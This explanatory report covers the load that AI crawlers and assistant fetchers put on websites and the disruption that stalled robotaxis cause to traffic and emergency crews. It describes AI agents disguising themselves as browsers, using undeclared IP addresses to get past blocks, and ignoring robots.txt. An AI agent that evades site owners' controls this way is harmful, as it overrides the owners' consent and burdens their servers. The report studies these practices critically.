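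Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, counts AI crawlers separately. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data in which requests from GPTBot rose 147% between July 2024 and July 2025, and requests from Meta's crawler rose 843%. Training made up 79% of AI crawler requests in July 2025 and 52% in June 2026, but the second figure covers a broader set of crawlers, so it doesn't show that training crawls declined. Chen and colleagues report that user-triggered fetches grew more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network during 2025. By the middle of that year, these fetches made up about a fifth of the AI bot traffic seen by Fastly, another company that sells bot protection.

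Cloudflare sees more of the web than almost anyone, and its commercial interest doesn't make these numbers wrong. But outsiders cannot easily check how it classifies visitors, and some of the institutions in Weinberg's survey distrusted its bot counts because they come bundled with its blocking service. Wikimedia's figures also show that bots' share of requests can differ from their share of costs.

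### Bills, outages and staff time

Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, gives the clearest figures on cost. Its post *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) describes a crawler that downloaded 73 terabytes of compressed files in May 2024, nearly 10 of them in one day. This cost Read the Docs over $5,000, or about 7 cents a gigabyte. At that rate, one download of the post's 5.9-megabyte example file cost about 0.04 cents, and 73 terabytes would be about 12 million downloads of that size.

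Most of these downloads gathered no information, because a bug made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly without checking whether they had changed. The example file had last changed in 2021. The crawler's owner later paid the bandwidth bill, so Read the Docs lost only its staff's time. The following month, someone used Facebook's content downloader to take 10 terabytes. Read the Docs emailed the contact address, but the email bounced, and Facebook never replied to any of its messages. After Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, traffic for downloaded files fell from about 800 gigabytes a day to 200.

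For smaller institutions, outages can matter more than bandwidth. In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, which helps galleries, libraries, archives and museums put their collections online, sent a survey to mailing lists in the field. Of the 43 institutions that replied, 39 had seen traffic grow. Of these, 27 attributed the growth to bots that collect AI training data, and seven more thought such bots might be responsible. Weinberg, who wrote the report on the survey, warns that institutions with bot trouble were more likely to reply, and that identifying who sent the traffic involved a good deal of guesswork.

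One server was running at under 25% of capacity until a swarm of bots pushed it to 100% shortly before 12:20. Staff rebooted it, but the bots were still arriving and it went straight back to 100%. The bots had gone by 12:55. Another institution estimated that it had one such incident a day, each lasting about three minutes, or about 18 hours a year. Some respondents found bots in their logs but noticed no harm.

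Queueing theory helps to explain the contrast. In the simplest model, with one server and requests that arrive at random, the average response time is

s / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average time the server needs to answer one request and ρ is the share of its capacity in use. Going from 20% to 40% of capacity raises the response time from 1.25s to 1.67s, which nobody notices. At 90% it is 10s, and at 95% it is 20s. The same crawl can therefore be harmless on a site with room to spare and disabling on a busy one. Staff also get little warning, because many analytics tools leave bots out of their reports, as Weinberg explains in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline* (2025).

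Repositories, the archives where universities and other institutions make research freely available, report similar trouble. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of members of the Confederation of Open Access Repositories. It received 66 replies, two-thirds of them from Europe, the United States and Canada. More than 90% of respondents had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to a summary by Amell (2025). The problems ranged from slow pages to complete outages. Because repositories chose whether to reply, the survey cannot show how common these problems are among all repositories.

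Staff lose time even when the site stays up. Dohe writes that swarms of crawlers pull library administrators away from essential security work. Some costs also spread to institutions whose own sites were not swarmed. In the GLAM-E survey, one company that hosts collections for other institutions had raised its fees by 10% to cover the extra traffic.

Bots that pass for people also distort a site's visitor statistics. One collection counted a million visits in an initial report in March 2025, then cut the figure to 125,000 after removing suspected bots. The board of another institution looked only at the total number of visitors. A museum that relies on that total could easily mistake a surge in bot traffic for a successful exhibition, and then have to explain the fall in visitors when the bots leave.

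Sources from 2026 show that the problem has continued but add few numbers. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) describes short spikes as easy to handle and the constant mass of bot requests as a structural problem. In November, *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) reported that bots were slowing or crashing academic library sites. OpenAIRE, a European open-science organization, set up a working group to collect evidence from repositories and make recommendations by the end of the year (OpenAIRE, *Addressing the Impact of AI Bots on Repositories*, 2026). Often nobody knows whose bots they are. TDL's *Battlebots for Repositories* (2026), notes for a meeting of repository staff in Texas, says "We don't know" who is behind them.

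### What sites gain, and what they could fix

Search engines have long sent readers to the sites they crawl. Dohe writes that libraries have benefited enormously from search engines and that many repositories depend on those readers. AI companies send fewer for each page they crawl. According to Cloudflare's figures for mid-2025, which *Towards an Agent-First Web* also collects, Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it referred, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000.

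These ratios are hard to interpret because training crawls aren't meant to produce visitors and the numbers depend on how a company labels its bots. Anthropic's ratio fell from about 4,600 in late June 2026 to below 2,000 in July as the company split its traffic among bots with separate purposes, according to *terms.txt*. The ratios also leave out the value of being cited. Wikimedia Deutschland counts Wikipedia among the most frequently cited sources in AI answers, and some institutions in the GLAM-E survey had noticed more visitors arriving from AI systems. But a citation rarely leads to a visit. In a Pew study cited by Chen and colleagues, people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary only 1% of the time.

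Some AI companies have moved to less wasteful ways of getting data. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity have signed up for Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that delivers data faster and in larger volumes than scraping can, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*.

Sites can also reduce the load themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recommends caching pages and serving ready-made files instead of pages that need a database. At Read the Docs, an outdated redirect made the crawler bypass the cache, so the crawler's bug cost far more than it would have otherwise. The company planned to fix the redirect. But a cache helps only when someone requests the same page again before the copy expires. It does little for a catalog with 1.8 million possible search pages, where almost every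 request is the first for that page. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the total load better-configured sites would avoid.

Duplicate crawling is harder for a single site to fix. If ten companies each copy the same archive, the archive serves every page ten times, although one shared copy could have supplied them all. Petrillo and Müller found that even teams within one company may collect the same data separately. EFF suggests that shared data providers could save each AI company from having to scrape every site itself.

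That requires a bulk copy to exist. In a comment on the Wikimedia post, an editor of Wikipedia's community newspaper noted that the Foundation had offered no public bulk download of its images and videos for over a decade, so even considerate developers had to fetch them one by one. Birgit Müller, who co-wrote the post, agreed that bulk downloads could help researchers and volunteer developers. She doubted they would stop companies from scraping, since companies probably prefer one tool that works on every site, and said bots were also scraping material the Foundation already offers in bulk.

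## What are the rules of polite crawling, and are they obeyed?

The oldest way to keep crawlers off part of a website is a text file named *robots.txt*, which states which pages automated visitors may request. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, proposed it in 1994 because crawlers were overwhelming his site. Search engines adopted the idea, and it remained an informal custom for over 20 years (Gary Illyes of Google, in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*). In 2022 the IETF published it as a proposed standard, RFC 9309.

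### How a crawler reads the file

A short robots.txt might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help
Crawl-delay: 30

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, has each crawler look for a group of rules under its own name. ExampleBot finds one, which bars it from the whole site. TinyBot finds none, so it follows the group marked with an asterisk, which disallows "/search" but allows "/search/help". When several rules fit an address, the longest one applies, so TinyBot may fetch /search/help/fees but not /search?lang=fi. It may also fetch /about, which no rule in the group covers.

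A group of rules for a specific crawler replaces the general group for that crawler, which can surprise site owners. If an owner gives ExampleBot one extra restriction and doesn't repeat the general rules, only the extra restriction applies to ExampleBot.

For the library catalog with nearly 1.8 million possible search pages, the line "Disallow: /search" in robots.txt would keep every crawler that obeys it out of those pages. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file for 24 hours, so the rule may not work at once. If the file doesn't exist, a crawler may request anything on the site. If the server answers the request for the file with an error code from 500 to 599, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, which reduces the load on a server that is already failing. But read literally, the standard treats the code 429, "Too Many Requests", like a missing file, so a site that answers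 a request for robots.txt with a 429 leaves the crawler free to fetch everything.

The standard doesn't limit crawling speed, so a crawler can comply with it and still overload a site. Crawl-delay, a common addition to the standard, sets a minimum number of seconds between requests, but crawlers may ignore it. With a 30-second delay, a crawler can fetch 2,880 pages a day and would need 615 days to fetch that catalog's search pages.

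Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and recommend real access controls for anything private, since anyone can read the paths listed in the file. This does not settle whether the file has any legal force.

Other customs cover some of what the standard leaves out. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues) lists what Cloudflare expects of a crawler. It should have an honest and unique name, a published list of network addresses, contact details and a clear purpose, and it should not flood sites with requests. Its operator should use a separate bot for each activity, so that a site can allow crawling for search but refuse it for training. A polite crawler also opens few connections at once, requests only pages that have changed,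 and uses a bulk download where the site offers one. An IETF draft on best practices for crawlers had expired by November 2026.

A crawler can follow some of these customs and not others. In *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of web tracking, the crawlers visited at most ten pages of a site in each configuration, one at a time, with typical gaps of 10 to 27 seconds. The researchers chose not to enforce robots.txt because they wanted to see what an ordinary visitor encounters. Such a crawler burdens a server far less than one that obeys robots.txt but requests 50 pages a second.

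### Which crawlers comply

Many sites now use robots.txt to refuse AI companies in particular. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) reports that 10.6% of the million most popular sites in Chrome browser data banned OpenAI's GPTBot completely. Many of the owners of these sites may object more to the use of their work for training than to the load on their servers.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment on compliance, using a busy website at Duke University. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, they report testing four versions of the site's robots.txt file for two weeks each. The first restricted almost nothing, the second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third banned most bots from all but one section of the site, and the fourth banned most bots entirely. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from both bans.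 Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the partial ban and 26% with the total ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules.

In the table, compliance with the delay is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, and compliance with the bans is the share of requests that went to permitted addresses.

| Crawler | 30-second delay | Partial ban | Total ban |
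|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The study's significance tests complicate its conclusion. The total ban seems to have changed the behavior of more crawlers than the 30-second delay did, even though average compliance with the ban was lower. Twelve crawlers complied significantly more under the ban, compared with only six under the delay. Many crawlers already left gaps of at least 30 seconds between requests before the rule existed, so they complied with the delay without changing their behavior.

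The figures for crawl delay also tend to overstate compliance. Kim and colleagues measured the delay separately for each network address and counted an address that sent only one request as compliant, so a crawler that sent one request from each of 1,000 addresses within a minute would score 100%.

Some apparent disobedience may have other causes. Apple's published policy is that Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and Duke's file let Googlebot crawl almost all of the site. Apple's policy departs from the standard, but following it isn't the same as ignoring the file. Each version of the file also ran only once, in a fixed order, so any change a company made to its crawler during those weeks would look like a response to the rules.

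During the total ban, 15 of 47 bots never requested the file. On other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it at least once a week. Impostors using the names of well-known bots could account for some violations, but probably not many. Kim and colleagues found signs of impostors for 18 bots, usually fewer than five requests each, though the university's filters may have removed others beforehand.

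The newest evidence, from tests by Chen and colleagues in autumn 2026, concerns user-triggered fetches. Anthropic's service had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and the researchers couldn't trace any request for it to xAI. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so no service broke a ban, but a service that doesn't read the file can't detect one.

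xAI's fetcher also used the names of ordinary Mac browsers, and in a sample of 100 of its requests only 38 came from hosting companies. An owner who wants to turn it away has no name to write in robots.txt. None of the three services asked whether a page had changed before downloading it again. When the test server failed and asked for a ten-second wait, OpenAI's service retried too soon. Anthropic's gave up, which is at least as considerate as waiting.

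### Is an agent more like a browser or a crawler?

ChatGPT-User complied fully with Duke's total ban on crawling in early 2025. OpenAI now states that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to it, because a person initiates each request. Anthropic states that its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for requests a person initiates, while xAI's documentation does not address the question, according to Chen and colleagues.

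Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity, an AI answer engine, could still reach pages after they had blocked its crawlers. In a test published in August 2025, Corral and colleagues registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in robots.txt, and set the firewall to block Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it described their contents in detail. They report that when a site blocked the declared crawlers, Perplexity identified itself as a browser and used IP addresses outside its published list. They estimate this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. In the same test, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

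Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misattributed the disguised traffic. According to PC Gamer, Perplexity said the requests came from BrowserBase, an outside cloud browser service it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Misattribution would explain most of the volume but not why Perplexity could describe sites that had banned it, though a few requests through BrowserBase might explain that.

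Perplexity also argued that the rules for crawlers shouldn't apply to assistants that act for users. Its *Agents or Bots?* (2025) contrasts these assistants with bots that index sites, and argues that a person who may open a page in a browser may also send software to read it. The wording of the standard gives this some support, since it defines rules for crawlers and does not mention fetches that a user triggers. Even Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* calls the new kind of program "truly a user's agent".

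Unlike a browser, which shows the page to the person who asked for it, an assistant passes the page to a model, and the person may never see the site. The services that Chen and colleagues tested also reused their stored copies to answer other people's questions, for anywhere from half an hour to more than a day. A service that does this is no longer acting only for the person who asked. An agent can also read far more than a person would. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of ChatGPT and Claude in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches.

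Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity depends on reading other people's sites, so each has a commercial interest in its position. For the owner of a small server, the number of requests matters more than whether a person triggered them. Either way, the assistant has no good reason to hide its name, which the owner needs to decide whether to allow its requests.

Agents that work inside the user's own browser are even harder for a site to distinguish from the user. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that Comet, Perplexity's browser, appears to request pages from the user's own computer and identify itself as Chrome.

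### What sites do when crawlers ignore the rules

Banning AI bots in robots.txt does little about scrapers that disguise themselves. Akamai, which sells protection against bots, reports that these scrapers generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots. By that measure, even if every AI bot obeyed a total ban, traffic from the two groups combined would fall by only about a quarter. A ban on all bots also shuts out small archives and research projects that obey the file. Site owners can exempt crawlers they know about, and Duke's list of exemptions included a name associated with the Internet Archive, but they can't exempt archives they haven't heard of.

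Sites therefore turn to defenses that do not depend on the visitor's cooperation. A *proof-of-work* gate makes the visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before it gets the page. The best-known example is Anubis, which the developer Xe Iaso wrote after Amazon's crawler had made Iaso's own server unstable. The site sends a random string, and the browser tries one number after another until a hash function, which scrambles data into a code of fixed length, produces a code that starts with d zeros. With codes written in base 16, this takes an average of

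16ᵈ

attempts, or 65,536 when d = 4. A recent laptop may need less than a second, but an old phone takes longer. If the gate delays each of 100,000 weekly readers by two seconds, they lose about 56 hours a week between them.

A scraper needs almost no computing power to solve the puzzle. At a million attempts a second, one processor core could pass about 1.3 million such gates a day. The gate still stops many bots because they don't run JavaScript, the language the puzzle is written in. None of the three fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested ran it, so such a gate would probably stop both Anthropic's service, which reads robots.txt, and xAI's, which poses as a browser. It also stops people who have turned JavaScript off for security or who use a text-only browser. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles used to check that visitors are human, take up readers' time too, and Kim and colleagues note that AI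 has made them easy for software to solve.

Another defense is a *tarpit*, which feeds a crawler an endless supply of fake pages. The site's owner can ban the tarpit's address in robots.txt so that crawlers that obey the file never enter. A research crawler that visits slowly but ignores robots.txt could still enter and collect false data. Generating the fake pages also uses some of the capacity that the owner is trying to save.

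A login requirement makes every reader register and can shut out search engines and web archives. Blocking network addresses takes less effort, but when a scraper uses home connections, a blocked address may later pass to an ordinary reader. Blocking a whole country shuts out all its residents, including any researchers who need the collection, while a scraper with rented connections elsewhere can continue.

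The people these defenses shut out are a second group of bystanders. The site's owner decides how strict the defenses are and sees the server's load fall, but readers who give up trying to get past them may never appear in the visitor statistics. So owners can easily make the defenses stricter than is best for everyone. Some owners don't make the choice themselves. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large network now blocks by default any bots it classifies as agents from pages with ads on new domains.

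### Signed names

If sites could verify who sent a request, they could admit well-behaved bots without admitting impostors. *Web Bot Auth* is a proposed way to do this with digital signatures. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), a bot's operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key on its own domain. The bot signs its requests with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Someone who only copies the bot's name cannot produce a valid signature. A site could then set a rate limit for the bot as a whole, however many IP addresses it uses.

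The IETF's working group had planned to submit the technical specifications for approval in April 2026, according to its charter page, *Web Bot Auth*. But the signing protocol became an official draft of the group only on September 1, 2026, according to the history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Some companies have started signing requests without waiting for the standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already doing so in August 2025. Meta began around October 12, 2026, without an announcement, but few of its requests were signed by the end of that month, according to Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026).

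A signature identifies the company that runs an agent but not the person using it. If one user of a shared agent abuses a site, the site may have to block the agent for everyone. Cloudflare now offers a scrambled user ID so that a site can act against a single account, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. This ID raises a privacy problem. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying an agent means for the people it acts for. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let sites admit wanted bots and limit their request rate without linking requests to particular senders.

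Signing is also voluntary, and the working group has ruled out developing ways to detect bots that don't take part. If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself but catches only 30% of those in disguise, a developer who cares only about access will choose the disguise. Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* similarly argues that agents will identify themselves only if sites don't punish them indiscriminately for it. The company has an interest in open access, but the incentive it describes does exist.

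### Preferences about AI use

A separate IETF group is working on a standard way for owners to state how AI companies may use their content. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define two categories, model training and search. An owner who accepts search but not training would write

train-ai=n, search=y

and any category that the owner leaves out counts as "unknown". If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. The draft, dated August 19, 2026, does not yet have the group's consensus. An earlier attempt to agree on a text had failed, and the group then cut back the contentious terms. Like robots.txt, the system includes no means of enforcement.

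The draft would not settle the dispute over user-triggered fetches. An assistant that reads a page to answer a question isn't training a model, and the search category excludes summaries, so neither preference clearly covers this use. In addition, the preferences apply to how a page is used after it is downloaded, but the server does the same work whether the page ends up in a search index or a training set.

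Chen and colleagues suggest that agents mark each request as either essential to the answer or merely exploratory, so that an overloaded site can serve the essential requests first. This could protect sites without shutting agents out, but only if agents label their requests honestly, and an agent could get faster service by marking every request essential.

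## What does a stopped robotaxi cost other people on the road?

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, that stops in a traffic lane can hold up a bus or an ambulance. The people behind it cannot block it the way a website can block a crawler, whose wasted page requests each cost the site's owner a fraction of a cent. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States and is a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

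### Stop, ask and wait

When a robotaxi's software is uncertain how to proceed, it usually stops the car and contacts *remote assistance*, staff who advise it from a distance. Motional, a smaller developer, describes its process in a letter that Senator Edward J. Markey's office published. The stopped car sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan to an employee, who approves the plan or suggests another. The software carries out the chosen plan only if its own checks find the maneuver safe. If that doesn't solve the problem, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send someone to help in person.

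Stopping is often right, because moving can be worse. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Remote staff can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

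Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way connection delay of 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds to staff abroad. Waiting for a free employee can take much longer. In February 2026, about 70 employees were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

That ratio works as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose each question takes one minute to answer, so 70 people can answer 70 a minute. Hardly any car waits if 35 questions arrive each minute, but if 100 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are standing in the road, and the next one will wait more than four minutes for an answer. Cars that run the same software are likely to hesitate at the same event, much like copies of one language model that all read the same error message.

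A rule that makes sense for a small fleet can therefore be bad for a large one. As an invented example, suppose that asking before crossing a dark intersection prevents one $100,000 crash in every 100,000 crossings, which makes each check worth $1. If the answer takes ten seconds and five people are waiting, they lose a total of 50 seconds, or about 28 cents at $20 an hour, so asking is worthwhile. If the answer takes ten minutes and 30 people are waiting, they lose five hours, or $100. Software that counts the risk of a crash but not the delay to people behind the car would ask in both cases.

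### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance before crossing. This worked for several hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, responses slowed, and cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

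Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM and had 1,593 "stoppage events". These are stops of two minutes or more in which, under the state's reporting rules, a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage, since that implies at most 63. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

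The larger number is a count of stops, which many people have misread as a count of cars. Local News Matters wrote that the blackout left over 1,500 of the vehicles inoperable, and SFCTA wrote in its own summary that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. With 829 cars in the area, the average was 1.9 stops per car. Some cars stopped repeatedly, and others may not have stopped at all.

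The count of stops is also a poor measure of harm. As Waymo points out, it includes cars that were waiting in ordinary traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. It also leaves out stops shorter than two minutes and gives a two-minute stop the same weight as a two-hour one. It shows only that the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo was blocking a bus or another city transit vehicle. One transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. If it had 40 people aboard, they lost a combined total of about 27 hours.

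Three of the incidents affected the fire department. At 2:20 PM, the first crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo so that other crews could get in. At 5:14, an ambulance set out for an address south of Market Street and came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when somebody would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient.

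The third incident was a fire in Chinatown. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another crew on Grant Avenue. The city had already sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's chief executive about the same car, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

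Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 center received about 40% more calls than on an average day, so people whose emergencies had nothing to do with robotaxis may also have waited longer.

SFMTA thinks its records miss many incidents, because staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. It also says it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout, which would have jammed the streets anyway. Waymo blames the outage for most of the gridlock, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of it the cars caused.

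### What went wrong, and what Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes a backlog of questions. In the first days, outside experts had suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection to remote staff, as Axios reported. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

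Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster.

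At the hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, also explained some of the delay in suspending the service. He said that Waymo's protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips in progress immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That is a reasonable way to treat customers, but in this case it also kept cars on the road that were blocking people who weren't customers.

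### Learning on public roads

With robotaxis, the trial is the operator's decision to release them into unfamiliar conditions. According to the summary of The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's fleet is spreading to 15 US cities and repeatedly encountering situations it has no set response for.

In a recent example, Waymo's cars had eight incidents in freeway lanes closed for construction between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt, but the construction workers in those lanes had taken part in a test without being asked. Shortly after California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, the company stopped all freeway trips nationwide. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. For now, the remedy is to keep them off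 freeways until Waymo is confident that they can handle closed lanes.

Companies do learn from such encounters. Motional turns its employees' answers into training data, which can improve every car in its fleet. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. These percentages show that the mix of questions changed, but not how often the cars request help. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose that figure.

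Even when such lessons benefit everyone on the road, a company can often learn them with less disruption to other people. "California loses power all the time," Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios. A company doesn't need a real blackout to learn what happens when hundreds of cars send questions to a few dozen people at once. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites with city officials present.

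The hotline had also failed before. On June 8, 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Six months later, the same failure affected bystanders again, with dispatchers on hold and the mayor texting.

### Ambulances, fire engines and police

San Francisco's complaints began when driverless service started in 2022. By August 2023 the city had received almost 600 incident reports, and its fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023). Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, so the city thought it was seeing only a fraction of the cases.

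Nicholson and colleagues also explain why a stopped robotaxi is harder to deal with than a confused driver. Firefighters can make eye contact with a driver, wave or shout. With a robotaxi, they may try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, then get permission to drive it away themselves. An officer directing traffic at a busy intersection can't leave to talk to the company through one car.

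In March 2026, during a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo stopped sideways across a street in the middle of a U-turn, blocking an ambulance. A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, and took nearly another minute to switch off the self-driving system. He then drove the car into a garage. The episode lasted less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Everyone followed the procedure and it worked, but it still took a police officer away from a shooting. The ambulance took another route, and the emergency service said the delay had no significant effect on patient care (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

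TechCrunch counted at least six emergencies through March, including that one, in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. On July 8, 2026, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of such interference. NHTSA (2026) lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It rejects the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The letter includes no incident count or rate per mile, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

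Some emergency workers think the problem is getting worse. In WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, San Francisco's fire chief says that Waymos now frequently block access to fire stations, which the department hadn't seen for a few years. An Austin police lieutenant says that the cars often fail to respond to officers' hand signals. Waymo's fleet grew by about half between February and November 2026, so incidents could have risen by about half even if the average car behaved no worse. But growth alone wouldn't explain why the cars have started blocking fire stations again.

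Robotaxis also take up emergency workers' time even when they aren't blocking anything. In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the city recorded 99 calls about passengers who had fallen asleep, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Most of the passengers did not need to go to the hospital.

### Crashes and mass stoppages

A badly placed stop can also cause a crash that doesn't involve the robotaxi. One rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the company had not cleared that car for freeways. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but after two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV swung out to pass and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.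 Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

Understanding AI found this case among 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, but in half of those the Waymo was at a stop sign or traffic light, as it should have been. Most of the 78 crashes seem to have been other drivers' fault. When Waymo may have been partly at fault, its car had nearly always been too cautious, stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Such stops don't always end in a crash. In March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area and stopped diagonally across a highway ramp for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it.

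As in the blackout, many robotaxis stopped at once after the fireworks on July 4, 2026. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Faster remote assistance could not have got the cars without power moving again. Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its operations, but the dead cars then added to that congestion, blocking traffic for hours according to Trock (2026), *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

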